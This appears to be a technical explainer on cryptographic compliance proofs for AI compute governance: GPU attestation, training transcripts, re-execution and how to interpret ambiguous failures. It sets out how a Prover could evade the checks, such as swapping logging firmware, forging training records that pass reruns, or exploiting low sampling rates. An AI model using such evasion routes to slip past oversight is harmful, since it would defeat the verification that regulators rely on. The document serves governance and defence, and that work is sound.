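# Responding to ambiguous failures of cryptographic compliance proofs in AI oversight

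## What a compliance proof is and how it can fail

A compliance proof is cryptographically protected evidence that the owner of AI computing hardware has followed a rule about its use. It may be a signed statement from a chip about its own firmware, a record of a training run that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, or the result of rerunning part of the declared work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that a training run for social benefit and one for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so an inspector who only counts chips learns little about how they are used. Few developers would let an outsider read their models and training data, but cryptographic evidence lets the outsider check a narrow claim while seeing little else.

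A broken part, a software bug, deliberate interference and a real breach of the rule may all make a compliance proof fail in the same way, with the checking party receiving a value that does not match or no value at all. A failure is ambiguous when it fits both an innocent and a guilty explanation. It is hard to decide what such a failure shows and what a regulator or a rival government may reasonably do about it.

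The Prover is the company or state that must show it is following the rule. The Verifier checks the evidence, and may be a domestic regulator, another state or an international body. Shavit assumes that the Prover is a "covert adversary", a party that will break the rule when it benefits, but only if it can still appear compliant. If a proof fails because the Prover broke the rule, such a Prover has a strong incentive to make the failure look accidental.

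Suppose a rule requires developers to declare every training run that uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers). The figure comes from the EU AI Act, which presumes that general-purpose models above it have high-impact capabilities and places extra duties on their developers. Such limits currently rely on developers to report their computing totals accurately. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical means of checking those totals.

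### One declared run, three kinds of evidence

A company might declare a run of 2 × 10^25 operations on 5,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. At the rate Shavit assumes for that chip, 10^15 operations a second, the run would take about 46 days if no chip idled, and longer in practice. The Verifier wants to know whether the declaration is true.

A compliance proof can begin with a chip's attestation, which is a signed statement by the device about its identity, firmware, configuration or workload. NVIDIA's data-center chips already produce one, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how it works on the H100. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, boot code that nobody can change loads and authenticates the firmware. The chip then combines its secret key with measurements of that firmware to derive a second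 key, which it uses only to sign attestation reports. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file is changed.

The checking software then collects a chain of five certificates that links the chip to NVIDIA's root certificate, verifies the signatures, and uses an NVIDIA online service to check whether any certificate has been revoked. Next it fetches the attestation report, which identifies the driver and firmware versions and holds 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The software uses the version identifiers to download a manifest of reference values, the measurements that a correctly configured device should report, and compares them with the records entry by entry. If an entry differs, the conclusion is only that the chip is "not in the expected state". If everything matches, the chip is still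 only "assumed" to be in an expected state, as *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on confidential AI systems, puts it.

Attestation provides useful but limited evidence of compliance with the sample rule. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation on NVIDIA's newer chips as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. The Verifier learns from 5,000 clean reports that 5,000 genuine chips started up with approved software, but not how long they trained or on what. NVIDIA also built the feature so that a tenant could trust a machine in someone else's data center, whereas under an AI rule the Prover may be both the tenant and the data center's owner.

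The Verifier needs a training record to learn what the chips did. In Shavit's design, the company keeps a transcript of the run containing its settings and random seed, the training data in order, and copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at intervals. The company submits only hashes of the transcript, which commit it to one version because any later edit would produce a different hash. The firmware on each chip interrupts the work at random moments, copies the portion of the weights then in memory, and stores a hash of the copy. An inspector who later finds such a hash on a chip can require the company to produce the transcript that leads to exactly those weights. After confirming that the transcript is authentic, the Verifier can add up the operations and compare the total with the declaration.

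If the company has to commit to its data and settings before training begins, it cannot invent a harmless training history that leads to the final weights, because it does not yet know what those weights will be. Shavit concedes that committing in advance is hard to extend to online reinforcement learning, because the training data do not exist until the model generates them.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a small-scale working version, a signed, append-only chain with an entry for each model update. Each entry links fingerprints of the weights before and after the update, the state of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the batch of data. They tested it on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the reference run, at about 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and needed at most 1.11 times the memory.

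A company can commit to a false record, so these designs add re-execution, in which the Verifier runs a sample of the declared work again to see whether the result matches. The Verifier picks two neighboring saved copies of the weights, W_i and W_{i+k}, k training steps apart. Starting from W_i, it trains on the recorded data for k steps to get its own version, W'_{i+k}. The segment passes if the distance between W_{i+k} and W'_{i+k} is below a small tolerance ε. This tolerance has to be above zero because hardware noise makes even honest repetitions differ. To protect the company's secrets, the work would take place on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted infrastructure of this kind "a tall order".

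Rerunning a sample of steps catches cheating only some of the time. In the simplest case, the Verifier reruns each recorded step with an independent probability of 1 percent. A single false step then escapes detection 99 times in 100, while a record with 300 false steps escapes about one time in 20. Liu and Sharma prove a similar bound for their system, and they also prove that a trainer who made no invalid update always passes, provided that every step replays exactly. In their practical version, the software that signs the entries runs on the trainer's own machine, so the bound on cheating holds only if the trainer cannot forge the software's behavior, which they assume without proof.

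Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a Prover show that a computation ran as specified without revealing its private inputs, would in principle remove the need for trusted clusters and trusted chips. However, they take far longer to produce than the computation they verify. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small add-on to a model, takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving is slow because the proof has to cover every intermediate value and uses exact arithmetic on large integers instead of the low-precision arithmetic AI chips are built for. If the same factor held for the 46-day run, which nobody has tried to prove, the same hardware would need about 126 years. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says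 that proving a full training process takes too much computation to be practical for models of this type. It instead proves that a finished model, fixed in advance, reaches a stated score on test data that the auditor picks afterwards. Its prototype handled the operations it covers in 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Such a proof could support a rule about what models can do, but not one about how much computation went into a model, because it doesn't cover training.

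### Pass, contradictory proof, missing proof

Each kind of evidence has three possible outcomes. It passes the check, it disagrees with the declaration or the reference value (a contradictory proof), or it was due but does not arrive (a missing proof).

| Evidence | Pass | Contradictory proof | Missing proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation | Every measurement matches a reference value | At least one measurement differs | The chip returns no report |
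| Training record | The transcript accounts for the weights that the chips logged | The disclosed files do not match the committed hashes | The Prover produces no transcript for weights that a chip logged |
| Re-execution | The rerun lands within the tolerance | The rerun lands outside it | The saved weights or data for the segment no longer exist |

None of these results shows whether the company followed the rule. Suppose that 40 of the 5,000 chips report a firmware hash that appears on no reference list. The check has failed for those 40 chips, but the sample rule required the company to declare its run, and it did. A technician may have installed the wrong version, or somebody may have replaced the firmware to stop the logging and hide a second, undeclared run. The hash would be the same in either case, and the attestation protocol does not record why the firmware changed.

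An agreement could narrow this gap by defining a refusal to cooperate with verification as a procedural violation in its own right, an option Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A Prover who withheld a proof would then have broken the procedural rule, but not necessarily the rule about training runs, and it would be a mistake to respond as though the first violation established the second.

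A pass isn't conclusive either, partly because inspectors check only a sample of chips. Shavit's scheme for chip inspections can be used to estimate the chance of missing a violation. Suppose a Prover with 100,000 chips secretly trains a model with twice the permitted computation. Only weights from the half of the training above the limit are incriminating, and for a limit of about 10^25 operations that half takes some 115,000 chip-days, or 3,800 chips for a month. If each chip logs its weights once every ten days on average, about 95 percent of those 3,800 will hold at least one incriminating hash. A chip drawn at random from the 100,000 therefore has about a 3.6 percent chance of being incriminating, and an inspector who draws *s* chips misses all the incriminating ones with probability (1 − 0.036)^*s*. Even to reduce the chance of missing such a run to just under one in ten, the inspector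 must draw a little over sixty chips a month; Shavit's own table gives 771 inspections a year.

Other doubts are harder to quantify. Gu and colleagues say NVIDIA's protections don't cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its wiring. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation, and relies on later inspection to find the damage. Researchers have also published attacks that produce false training records that pass the original method of re-execution.

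Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks, confirming that declared computing complies with the rules and confirming that no large undeclared computing exists. A flawless set of proofs for the 46-day run completes only the first. It is uncertain how much undeclared computing there might be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the remaining 4.5 million belong to known smaller firms, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

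### What exists in late 2026

Chip attestation is the only part of this machinery that is an ordinary commercial product. NVIDIA introduced it for GPUs with the H100 generation and kept it in Blackwell. Baker and colleagues describe some on-chip security features as already common because customers want them for cybersecurity, but these features were not built to enforce rules on training.

The closest thing to a deployment for oversight is still only planned. In February 2026 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that had approval to buy NVIDIA's most powerful chips, announced its intent to develop an "enhanced assurance framework" for American chips in its data centers. Combs reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that a senior US official told a congressional committee the framework would be voluntary and would use cryptographic tracking and checks on end users. The framework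 is meant to assure Washington that nobody gains improper access to exported chips, and it does not address how much training anyone does with them.

Below that level are prototypes, including Liu and Sharma's system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two others as of mid-2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is assembling a re-execution pilot on a single rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, with devices that tap the network traffic between them. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to break the mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. These are the builders' own accounts, and a single rack is far smaller than a frontier training cluster. Still, the field has mostly lacked adversarial tests that report negative findings, and Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies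 had yet to be built or stress-tested.

Estimates differ on how soon that might change. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that verifying rules on AI in data centers appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. Ansari is more pessimistic. In his ranking of 20 hardware mechanisms, the ones a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering of computation and cryptographic proof of training, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough chips. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the Oxford report includes some agreements that existing hardware can already support, while Ansari's timetable is for mechanisms that designers must build into new chips.

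Everything else is still a proposal, though the proposals have begun to reach officials and diplomats. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, lists hardware attestation and audit trails that are hard to falsify among the mechanisms for verification. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which considers how the two countries might turn shared safety commitments into concrete claims that each could check. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which it presents as complementary. It adds that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research, testing and contact with public authorities. Treating the approaches as complementary is an important design choice for handling a failed proof, because a Verifier with other evidence does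 not have to settle the matter on the cryptography alone.

Few of the treaty proposals rest on cryptography alone. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them in July 2026. Four include cryptographic proof of training, three include rerunning declared workloads, and seven include on-site inspectors. They divide an international agreement into its rules, its technical mechanisms, and the institutions that enforce the rules, resolve disputes and penalize violations. Their taxonomy covers the technical mechanisms but not the institutions, which is a fair limit for a feasibility study. It therefore describes how an inspector might find a suspicious chip, but not who decides how to interpret that finding. Baker and colleagues go a little further and include an appendix on how to act on ambiguous findings.

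## Four causes of a failed proof and the evidence that separates them

When 40 chips report an unknown firmware hash, the cause could be a hardware fault, a software bug, tampering or a violation. A hardware fault is an unintended defect or physical disturbance that makes a component return a wrong result or no result. A software bug is an unintended error in a program, setting or reference list, in either the Prover's or the Verifier's software. Tampering is deliberate interference with the device or record that produces the proof, whatever its purpose. A violation is a breach of the substantive rule, such as an undeclared training run above the limit.

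Faults, bugs and tampering explain why the evidence went wrong, whereas a violation concerns what the Prover did with its chips. A violation can therefore occur with or without the other three. A technician who switches off logging because it slows a declared run has tampered with the evidence, but the run still complies with the rule. A company can also train an undeclared model on chips whose firmware and logs nobody has touched, and the logs will hold evidence of the violation.

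Outsiders can also make a compliant operator's evidence unreliable. DigiCert (2020), which issues certificates for websites, shut down one of its public logs after finding that software flaws might have exposed the log's signing key, though it did not believe anyone had misused the key. If someone stole an AI company's attestation keys, nobody could rely on its proofs, even if the company had broken no rule on training.

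A bug that the operator knowingly leaves in place is harder to classify. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2022-3500 keylime* describes a flaw in Keylime, an open-source tool that checks the integrity of servers. In versions before 6.5.1, an unhandled error could leave a server listed as correctly attested when no attestation was happening. An operator who read the warning and kept the old version has not interfered with anything, so by the strict definition the cause is still a bug. But the operator benefits as it would from tampering, and the machines look the same whether or not anyone read the warning. Only update histories, internal messages and staff can show what the operator knew. An agreement could avoid this dispute by setting a deadline for installing published fixes and treating a missed deadline as a procedural violation.

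### Hardware faults

A hardware fault typically appears as one chip or server that fails while its neighbors pass with the same software. Baker and colleagues consider such errors very rare. They cite two studies, from 2011 and 2015, that put the rate of soft memory errors, in which a stored bit changes without lasting damage, at up to one and up to thirty per billion device-hours. At those upper limits, a fleet of 100,000 chips, which runs for 876 million hours a year, would have about 1 or 26 of these errors annually.

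Operators of AI clusters have recorded much higher rates, partly because they count other kinds of failure. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analyzed 855 days of logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its GPUs automatically correct a single flipped bit in memory, but a double-bit error (two flipped bits together) needs further recovery steps. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, cites an estimate for failures of any kind in a much larger cluster.

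Silent data corruption is a particular problem for re-execution. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines it as a symptom of faults in which a processor gives an incorrect result without any hardware indication. Google reported one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta blamed silent corruption for some interruptions while training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 chips.

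| Source | What it counts | Rate | Scaled to 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Soft memory errors | Up to 1 or 30 per billion device-hours | 1 to 26 a year |
| *LLM-PRISM* | Interruptions blamed on silent corruption | 6 in 54 days on 16,000 chips | About 250 a year |
| Cui and colleagues | Double-bit memory errors | 32 in 855 days on 848 chips | About 1,600 a year |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | Failures of any kind | One every 30 minutes on 100,000 chips | About 17,500 a year |

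The scaling assumes that errors grow in proportion to the number of chips. Most of Delta's double-bit errors occurred on six GPUs during the testing phase, so an established fleet should have a lower error rate. But Meta could count only the corruption it noticed, so its count may be too low. Newer chips are not necessarily more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that the H100 runs less than a third as long between memory errors as the older A100. Most of the 17,500 failures would stop a job or take a chip offline, and the Verifier would get a missing proof or a gap in the record. Silent corruption lets the job continue and can later make an honest training segment fail its rerun.

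Faults often cluster in a few parts, so moving a suspect part is a useful test. A single Delta GPU produced 99 percent of the system's 38,905 "uncontained" memory errors, which are errors the chip failed to confine to the affected program. If the failure recurs when the chip is moved to another server, the problem is in the chip. If the old server still fails with a different chip, the cause is in that server or its software. A swap can't show whether the chip wore out or somebody damaged it. The Verifier may also have to act before the part leaves the building. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor.

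The chip's own error code may not identify the cause. Delta logged 2,136 errors in which a coprocessor that helps manage the GPU stopped responding to the driver. According to Cui and colleagues, either a firmware bug or a demanding workload can cause this error. Even operators with full access to their machines group different problems together. *From Detection to Recovery* notes that of the servers they remove from a cluster, some have confirmed hardware failures, some have only slowed down, and some are removed as a precaution.

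Repeating the check is the easiest test, and Baker and colleagues recommend it for computations with large discrepancies. It works well for a temporary disturbance, but a permanent fault may give the same wrong answer every time. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) injected a fault of this kind into attention, a central operation in language models. Repeated runs gave identical results, although the error was about a hundred times its normal level.

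They caught the fault by checking the result against the mathematics of the operation. For a claimed matrix product C = AB, the simplest version of this check picks a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx. If C is correct, the two agree apart from rounding. Each additional random vector at least halves the chance of missing a wrong product. This takes far less work than multiplying the matrices again.

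A second chip can provide independent evidence of a hardware fault. The outputs of the two identical cards in Alpay and Başaran's test matched to the last bit on deterministic operations, so a fault in one card would have produced a mismatch. But agreement between chips is weaker evidence against a dishonest Prover. An attacker who knew the random vectors in advance could tailor an error to them, so that a result wrong by half its magnitude passed on four matching witnesses at once. Deriving the vectors from the claimed output prevented this.

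### The log that one flipped bit broke

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that list the certificates browsers use to identify websites. It lets a site's owner discover certificates issued without permission. The operator of a log hashes every certificate, combines the hashes repeatedly until a single "root" hash remains, and signs and publishes that root. Anyone can download the certificates and recompute the root. If the result differs from the published root, somebody may have altered the log to conceal a malicious certificate, or a malfunction may have caused the difference.

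*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes such a mismatch in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. On June 30, 2021, Ayer's monitoring software calculated a root from the log's first 65,569,149 entries, and it did not match the one DigiCert had signed. Google's Chrome team had also noticed problems. Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066, and DigiCert then reported that the entry had "shifted one bit" before the company signed the root.

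Ayer checked this explanation himself by computing the correct 256-bit hash of the certificate, flipping each bit in turn, and looking for the result in the log's tree of hashes. When he flipped the lowest bit of the first byte, the altered hash appeared in the tree and led to the signed root. This all but rules out a substituted certificate, because a different certificate would have an unrelated hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct one whose hash differs from a chosen value by exactly one bit.

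The single changed bit did not prove that a cosmic ray was responsible. A program error could also change one bit, as could a person with access to the server, although a saboteur would have gained little except the loss of the log. In his original message to the mailing list, Andrew Ayer called a hardware error only the "most likely explanation". O'Brien (2021) announced Chrome's decision in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* and wrote that there was no evidence of fault by DigiCert. No one identified a defective part, so the public explanation rests on the pattern of the damage.

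DigiCert could not repair the log. Finding a certificate that produced the damaged hash would have meant breaking the hash function, and DigiCert could not sign a corrected root because it had already signed one for a log of that size. Chrome retired Yeti 2022 on July 21, 2021. It still counted receipts that the log had issued earlier if the certificate also had a receipt from a log that Chrome had not retired. Browsers already required receipts from several logs, so most website owners did not have to do anything. Seven logs had failed before this one, also without affecting web users.

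The same test could clear a company whose chip had stored a damaged hash of its weights. The Verifier would need only the expected hash and the damaged one, not the weights. The test would not work if the bit flipped in the weights before the chip hashed them, because the resulting hash would look nothing like the expected one. The Verifier would then have to test a flip in every bit of the weights, and a 100-gigabyte file contains 800 billion bits. Separate hashes for small blocks of the file would make that search manageable.

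### Software bugs

A software bug tends to affect every machine running the same version, often starting on the day of an update. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) explains that even a correct update can cause a failure, because the changed files no longer match the reference values. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating-system updates caused false alarms of this kind. Ruffin and colleagues also found five weaknesses that let an attacker escape detection, so the same checking method could pass a compromised machine.

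GPU attestation can similarly fail on a chip that works properly if a certificate in the chain expires, the revocation service goes down, or the chip maker has not yet published reference values for a new driver. The Verifier or the manufacturer may therefore be responsible for fixing the failure.

One remedy is for the software's publisher to sign the hashes of updated files so that the Verifier can recognize an approved change. An unapproved change would remain ambiguous, but the Verifier can then compare sites that use the same firmware, preferably including a machine of its own that the Prover has never handled. If they all fail in the same way, a bug is much more likely than tampering by one Prover, though tampering at the supplier would produce the same pattern. The Verifier also cannot tell from this comparison whether anyone exploited the bug before it was found.

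Maintenance records can help when the first symptom appears long after the cause. Gable (2022), in *Oak 2022*, reported that another certificate log was serving a few entries with timestamps days or weeks later than those around them. His team traced the error to a database migration on December 9, 2021, more than three months before the report. Rowley (2022), in *Yeti CT log database issue*, described a later failure in the Yeti logs, in which a database was practically impossible to recover, partly because it held so many records. In July 2025 Chrome announced that it was retiring another Yeti log after unrecoverable errors (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*). A Verifier who had seen only the Yeti 2022 bit flip could easily overestimate how often a broken record has such a simple explanation.

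### Tampering and violations

Tampering has no typical first sign. Clumsy tampering may cause a mismatch or no response, much like a fault, while skilled tampering produces a pass. An inspector can read the firmware directly from a suspect chip, compare it with the version in the attestation report, and examine the seals on the server. But seals are little help in detecting changes made over the network, and a broken seal isn't conclusive because technicians regularly open machines for repair.

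The strength of these tests also depends on the Prover's resources. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, conclude that anti-tamper techniques may have to withstand attacks by states. An intact seal is therefore weaker evidence when the data center belongs to a government than when it belongs to a small company. With only an ordinary user's access, Alpay and Başaran tried to cause silent errors through sudden power demands and sustained heat, and produced none. They conclude that the threat lies with rare defective parts and privileged attackers. This is reassuring for customers who share hardware, but less so for a Verifier whose Prover owns the data center.

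Even firm proof of tampering does not show what the chips computed in the meantime. To learn that, the Verifier needs evidence that the tampering could not have altered. Baker and colleagues propose power sensors and network taps outside the chips, whose records the Verifier could compare with the declared work. A large mismatch would suggest undeclared activity, but would not by itself show that the activity was training or that it exceeded the limit.

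An undeclared run on untouched chips may produce no failed proof until an inspector finds hashes in their logs that no declared transcript explains. The Prover's staff could help explain them. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers, managers, data-center workers and the engineers needed to evade monitoring could all know about a violation. Their testimony could also establish whether the company acted deliberately, which hardware measurements cannot.

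### Old evidence and wrong evidence

Evidence can also be genuine but too old to describe a device's current state. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a roadside unit that controls a traffic signal. An approaching emergency vehicle requests the right of way, and the unit must decide whether to grant it before the vehicle arrives. The team simulated the vehicle and the intersection but used a real roadside computer, which by default produced new evidence of its own integrity every two seconds.

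The scheme grants a request only if the latest integrity check passed, its evidence is no older than a freshness limit F, and the decision takes no longer than D = d/v, where d is the vehicle's distance and v its speed. Unlike an ordinary gate, which only permits or denies, the scheme reports which condition failed, so the operator learns whether the evidence was bad, the evidence was old or the decision was late.

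In the hardware tests, the original two-valued gate refused both an unregistered vehicle device and a genuine one whose request went to a roadside computer with a modified file. The new scheme classifies both as integrity failures. The researchers also calculated how often old evidence would matter across 60 combinations of distance, speed and evidence age. With new evidence every two seconds, 46 combinations met the conditions in at least 95 percent of the measured response times. With new evidence every ten seconds, which the checking software also allowed, only 24 did. The original gate would have permitted requests in the other cases too, because it did not check the age of the evidence.

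In Nikou and colleagues' comparison, a two-valued gate denied a tampered device and would have permitted one with old evidence, treating old evidence as good. They argue that such a gate cannot separate the two devices, but that would be true only if it enforced an age limit and reported every refusal in the same way. The result for old evidence was calculated from the settings, not tested in a separate experiment, and the study covers one intersection with 50 response times measured under normal network load.

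In AI oversight, naming the reason for a failure would keep an expired report from being mistaken for a firmware mismatch. Age could matter a great deal, since a report from the start of the 46-day run would be 46 days old at the end unless the Verifier requested a new one. But a named reason would not explain why the firmware didn't match.

### Four racks with the same error

Suppose a chip in each of four racks in one data center has logged a hash that matches no weights in the company's training record. In rack A, a stray bit flip damaged the stored hash. In rack B, an approved update made the logger read the correct weights in the wrong order, which produced the wrong hash. In rack C, a technician installed altered software that logs random values, because the real logger slowed down a declared run. In rack D, the logger correctly hashed the weights from an undeclared run, which used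 the rack and thousands of other chips for three weeks.

The Verifier runs a short, known job on each rack and checks the new hash. It then compares the old hash bit by bit with the hashes it expected. Finally, it runs the declared software on its own clean machine.

| Rack | Cause | Known job on the rack | Old hash one bit from an expected hash? | Declared software on a clean machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
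| A | Hardware fault | Passes | Yes | Passes |
| B | Software bug | Fails | No | Fails |
| C | Tampering without a violation | Fails | No | Passes |
| D | Violation without tampering | Passes | No | Passes |

Racks A and D both pass when the Verifier repeats the check. This result is expected after either a brief hardware disturbance or an undeclared run that has ended. If the Verifier closed the case there, it would clear rack D, the only rack that took part in a violation. The bit-by-bit comparison distinguishes the two causes. A Prover who could rewrite the log might imitate rack A's single-bit error, but would do better to write the expected hash and avoid the failure.

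If the bit had flipped in rack A's weights before the chip hashed them, rack A's row in the table would be identical to rack D's. The Verifier would then have to look at other chips, because an isolated fault should leave one or a few unexplained hashes, whereas a run across thousands of chips should leave many.

The test on the clean machine distinguishes rack B from rack C, because the declared software fails there only if it is defective. Rack C is still the hardest case to resolve. Its random values hide what the chips did, and the Verifier has only the technician's word that they performed the declared run. If the company had installed the same altered software on rack D before using it for the undeclared run, racks C and D would have given identical results in all three tests.

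## How often honest operators fail a check

Before anyone swaps a chip or reads a log, a Verifier can estimate how likely it is that a failed proof comes from a violation. The estimate needs three numbers. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that a check fails when the Prover has complied with the rule. The detection rate, d, is the probability that it fails when the Prover has violated the rule. The base rate, v, is how common violations are before anyone makes a check. Bayes' rule combines them:

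P(violation | failure) = vd / (vd + (1 − v)f)

The numerator is the share of all checks that involve a violation and fail. The denominator is that share plus the share of all checks that honest operators fail.

### One failure among 10,000 servers

Suppose the Verifier checks 10,000 servers every day and f is 0.0001. Even if every operator complies, the Verifier should expect an average of one false alarm a day, and at least one on about 63 percent of days. This value of f is an assumption, but not a pessimistic one, since the failure rate cited earlier for a 100,000-chip cluster is about 0.0005 per chip per day.

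Suppose that one check in a million takes place during a violation (v = 0.000001) and that the check catches 99 percent of violations (d = 0.99). Out of a billion checks, 1,000 would take place during a violation, and 990 of those would fail. About 100,000 honest checks would fail too. About 1 percent of failures would therefore come from violations, and the rest would be false alarms.

A more sensitive check would hardly help, because the detection rate d can only rise from 0.99 to 1. Reducing false alarms would help much more: if the false alarm rate f fell to a hundredth of its value, about half of all failures would come from violations.

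The Verifier can also check the same server again. The 1 percent from the first failure then replaces v in the formula. If an honest server is no more likely to fail the second check than the first, a second failure raises the probability of a violation to about 99 percent. But a worn-out part or a defective driver can cause both failures. If an innocent fault repeats half the time, f for the second check is 0.5, and the second failure raises the probability only to about 2 percent. A second check is therefore most useful when the likely innocent causes of the first failure would not affect it.

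The answer also depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody has measured for violations of AI rules.

| Base rate of violations | After one failure | After two independent failures | After two failures, if innocent faults repeat half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 99% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | Over 99.9% | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Two governments could accept the same measurements and error rates and still disagree about a single failure, with one thinking it almost certainly innocent and the other thinking it almost certainly guilty. More testing of the chips would not settle this, because the governments disagree about how the Prover is likely to behave. Independent second checks would narrow the disagreement, as the third column shows.

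The formula also assumes that servers fail independently, but a large training run or a firmware update can affect thousands of chips at once. If false alarms were independent and averaged one a day, ten or more would occur on the same day about once in 25,000 years, whereas one bad update could cause that many in an afternoon. A Verifier who multiplied the probabilities for ten failing servers would be nearly certain of a violation, but only because of the independence assumption.

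Detection rates can be far below 0.99 when the Verifier samples. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system that splits the running of a 70-billion-parameter model into pieces and demands cryptographic proofs for a few of them. If M pieces are open to sampling, b of them are false and the Verifier picks s at random, the chance of picking at least one false piece is

1 − C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. In the system's recorded plan for the 70-billion-parameter model, M was 161 and s was 3, so a single false piece would be picked only 1.86 percent of the time. With 50 false pieces the figure would be about 68 percent. A low detection rate makes a pass less reassuring, and it also weakens a failure as evidence. If d were 0.0186 in the server example and nothing else changed, a failure would mean a violation only 0.02 percent of the time.

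### Why honest runs disagree

Broken parts and bugs cause some false alarms, but in re-execution, ordinary rounding can cause them too. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so a working machine can get a different result when it adds the same numbers in a different order. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

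AI chips split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and the way they combine the pieces depends on the chip and its software, so their results can disagree. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other sources of disagreement. Some hardware computes a × b + c in one instruction that rounds once, and some uses two that each round. Some processors keep extremely small numbers, while others replace them with zero. The same random seed produces different random numbers on an NVIDIA chip, an Apple chip and an ordinary processor.

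Even a single machine can give different outputs for the same input. A server that answers several users at once groups their requests into batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialized subnetworks, the choice of subnetworks can also depend on what else is in the batch. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model, run 1,000 times on the same input with random sampling switched off, produced 80 different outputs.

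### The first tolerances

A Verifier who insisted on identical results would therefore accuse honest operators. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the first scheme for checking training by re-execution, already allowed for differences. It was meant to let a model's owner prove that they had trained it. The verifier reruns segments of training as described earlier, and *Proof-of-Learning* calls the distance between the rerun's result and the saved weights the reproduction error.

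To decide how much error to allow, they compared it with a reference distance, the gap between two models that had the same design and data but different starting weights and a different order of data. The threshold δ has to satisfy

largest honest reproduction error < δ < reference distance

Honest records fail if δ is too low, but if δ is too high, the check accepts a record that has nothing to do with the model.

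They tested this on small image classifiers, one of which trained for 78,000 steps. When they repeated one step at a time, the honest error was about 0.001 of the reference distance, which left ample room for a threshold. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights with the same data in the same order, the error was about 0.96 of the reference distance, so an honest repetition ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. They attribute this to the little independent noise that every step adds, which makes the number of possible training paths grow exponentially with the length of the run. This is why re-execution schemes check short segments between saved copies.

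A standard software setting that makes operations repeatable cut the whole-run error on the smaller classifier only to about 0.57, while slowing the run considerably and lowering accuracy by more than one percentage point. The setting made no difference on the larger classifier.

The reference distance is a generous upper limit for the threshold, δ. Two unrelated models differ far more than an honest record differs from one with a few altered batches of data, so a threshold just below the limit would let many violations pass. Jia and colleagues suggested setting δ near the average size of a few training updates, and noted that it depends on the hardware, the model, the data, the interval between saved copies and the training settings. They also suggested that the law could prescribe acceptable ranges. Because δ depends on so many things, a treaty could more sensibly prescribe how to measure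 honest error than set a number.

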